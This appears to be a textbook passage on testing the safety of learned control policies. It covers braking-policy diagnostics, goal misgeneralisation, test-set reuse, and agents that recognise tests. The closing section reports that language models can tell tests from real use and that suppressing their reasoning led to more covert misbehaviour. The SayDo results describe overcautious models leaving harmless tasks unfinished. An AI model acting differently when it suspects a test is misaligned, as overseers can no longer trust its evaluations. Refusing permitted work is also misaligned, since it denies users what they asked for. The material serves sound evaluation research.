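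The logs provide an easier check. A always starts braking at 45 metres if it has that much room, whereas the other policy starts at 23 metres when travelling at 10 m/s and at 48 metres at 20 m/s. A therefore doesn't adjust its braking distance to its speed, so it stops needlessly early when it is moving slowly. Training on weaker brakes alone might only teach it to stop even earlier.

Policy C looks fairly robust on the shifted tests but fails every boundary-critical one. The other three policies passed all the boundary-critical tests, so those tests were feasible. C might brake late, or it might behave erratically in close starts because they are unfamiliar. Testing with larger margins, measured in seconds, can distinguish these explanations, as it did for the earlier policy that braked 0.1 seconds late. C always collides when it has less than 0.3 seconds to spare and never when it has more,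 so it brakes late by a constant delay.

A constant delay could mean that the policy reacts slowly to obstacles, or that it has learned to brake at a fixed time after the start, whatever is on the road. To distinguish these, the tester can start the vehicle on an empty road and make an obstacle appear two seconds later. A policy that only reacts slowly would keep driving until the obstacle appeared, but C would already be braking.

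**D** has the best safety result in every column and is almost useless. To check whether a policy like this is responding to danger or stopping everywhere, the tester can remove the danger and see whether the policy still stops. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used this kind of control with general-purpose AI models operating a simulated robot arm. The two models with the fewest unsafe actions left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the robot step by step. In separate tasks with both a hazard and a safe way around it, they took the safe way only 16% of the time and otherwise declined or asked a question. Caution doesn't explain every unfinished task, since 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks across all six models followed a failed robot command.

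### What an average hides

The three collision rates average 3.6% for A, 33.3% for B, 35.5% for C and 0.9% for D. B and C look almost equally unsafe, although B needs to handle weaker brakes and C needs to react faster. D ranks first because the average ignores reward.

B and C would have different average collision rates if the shift were milder. With braking at 5.5 m/s² instead of 4, B would collide in 37.5% of shifted tests and C in 0.2%, so B's average would fall to 12.5% while C's would stay above 33%.

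An equal average would be a sensible estimate of risk only if each family made up a third of real driving. Suppose instead that 1% of trips have weak brakes and 0.1% have a tight start with normal brakes. B would then collide in about 1% of trips and C in about 0.16%. If weak brakes occurred in only 0.01% of trips, B would collide in 0.01% and C in about 0.1%. Whether B or C is safer therefore depends on where the vehicle will drive, and can't be worked out from the average alone.

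### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

All these failures involve braking too late for the conditions, but a policy that brakes well can also fail by braking for the wrong thing. Suppose every obstacle in training stood on a painted line and the policy learned to stop at the line. The three families change the distance, the margin and the brakes, but the policy can pass them all if the obstacle stays on the line. If an obstacle then stands 10 metres before the line, a policy that brakes at 6 m/s² to stop at the line will hit it at about 11 m/s.

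This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as though it had a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

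Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from cases where it pursued the wrong goal and reached the end without the coin. A single success rate would have combined these two kinds of failure.

They also had to work out which wrong goal the agent was pursuing. It might have learned to move right or to move towards the wall at the end of the level, which look the same in ordinary levels, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

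Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward but its path is more likely to come from a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal than from a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid, this comparison gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that headed for the wrong place and about 7% to one that had merely memorised a route. It also gave 99.99% to a policy that always reached the right place, so it detects competence, but only the reward shows whether the goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

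*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. This excludes some cases that others call goal misgeneralisation. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), for example, a policy in the form of a readable decision tree was trained to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The tree showed that the policy mostly followed the wall, which was enough to solve its one training layout. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it seems better described as a failure of capability.

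The distinction affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that gets better at predicting its environment can also get better at pursuing the wrong goal. For instance, if a vehicle has wrongly learned to stop at the painted line, more practice with weak brakes would help it stop there more precisely.

#### Tests that separate two goals

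Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing an unintended goal, which they call a proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can lose the agent a lot of the intended reward. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, pursuing the proxy loses nothing on the others, and total reward is between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training usually finishes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the training reward can't rule this policy out.

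In their experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal in two tasks, and about 1% in a third. Langosco and colleagues had found that results in CoinRun improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, so the share required varies from task to task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. This usually gave agents more practice on the distinguishing levels and helped them learn the intended goal from fewer such levels. It didn't always work, especially when those levels were too rare to find. In one task, a method that had to estimate the best achievable reward did worse than random selection.

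Nominal tests are as likely as training to miss a wrong goal, because cases that distinguish it from the right one are equally rare in both. Testers therefore need to list the features that always accompany the danger in training, such as its colour or position, and build shifted tests that separate each feature from the danger. They can't list every such feature, so a policy that passes may still rely on one they didn't think of.

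#### Scoring competence and safety separately

Langosco and colleagues' two counts also suit safety tests, with one addition for policies that do nothing. Cao and Bansal sort episodes into three groups: safe completions, violations, and episodes with neither.

For the vehicle, the task could be to stop within 12 metres of the obstacle without hitting it. B would then succeed in every nominal test, and A, C and D in about 2% or fewer. B would commit a violation in every shifted test. So B is the only useful policy under normal conditions and the most dangerous one with weak brakes, which a violation rate alone wouldn't show.

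### Reusing a test set

A team that changes its policy after seeing test results has begun to train on the test set, even if the training code never loads the test environments. As the earlier example of ten equally good policies showed, the policy with the best test result looks safer than it is, and this bias grows with the number of policies tried. If 100 policies each have a true violation rate of 5% and are tested on 1,000 environments, the lowest measured rate will average about 3.3%, assuming the policies' errors are independent.

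Looking at individual failures speeds this up. If a team writes a special rule for each of the 50 environments its policy failed, the violation rate on that set falls to zero, but it could still be 5% on new environments.

Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) report what may be a real case in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*. Their agent followed written instructions to do household tasks in simulated rooms. They used one set of unseen rooms to choose the network's design and training length. The benchmark's organisers kept another set on a private server that accepted one submission a week from each account. In the rooms used for selection, their agent completed 13.8% of the tasks and the strongest competing agent completed 12.55%. In the private rooms, their agent completed 8.57% and the competing agent 15.43%.

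Results varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the lead of 1.25 points in the first set was weak evidence. The gap of almost 7 points in the private rooms is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove that reuse was the cause. The competing agent did better in the private rooms than in the first set, so those rooms may have suited it. Kim and colleagues suspect that such reversals are common but seldom published, because researchers usually keep changing a model until it does well on the test.

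The standard precaution is to keep one set for choosing between policies and another for the final result. *SEAL* (2026), a study of agents and their training environments, selects model versions on a separate development set and uses the reported test set only for final evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using different distributions for training, validation and final testing, and holding out whole scenarios as well as random seeds. This is good advice for shifted tests, but nominal tests need new draws from the training distribution.

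#### Sealed and refreshed sets

A sealed set stays fixed and hidden, so results from different years are comparable. It still becomes less reliable if developers keep receiving scores from it, and limiting submissions only slows this down. If a team submitted a new policy to the set of 1,000 environments above every week for a year, and all 52 policies were equally good, it could expect its best result to be about 1.6 points better than the policies' true performance.

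In a refreshed set, new test environments replace the old ones after each round. A policy that scored best in earlier rounds then has no unfair advantage, because the new environments played no part in its selection. The new set may happen to be easier or harder than the previous one, so the tester should run both the old and new policies on it.

Refreshing works best for nominal tests, because a simulator can produce new draws with little effort. It works less well for shifted tests. Once a team knows that the final test uses brakes of 4 to 5 m/s², it can train for that range, and new draws from the same range won't show how the policy handles a change the team didn't prepare for. The tester has to hold back a whole type of change, such as a faulty distance sensor, and choose another once the team has seen the results. Boundary-critical tests fall in between, because the speeds and layouts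 are easy to replace, but a team that knows the margins can tune its policy to those margins alone.

Public benchmarks are especially exposed because anyone can optimise for them. Alt has published the SayDo tasks and is therefore building a separate held-out set.

### Agents that recognise a test

Capable language-model agents add another problem because they can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on it. In Alt's study, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. However, across the models,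 suspicion was more common when they gave a single answer than when they controlled the robot step by step, and single answers were also less often unsafe. Stronger evidence comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour. Recognition weakens the nominal, boundary-critical and shifted families alike, because an agent that responds to being tested could pass every test and behave differently in deployment, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.
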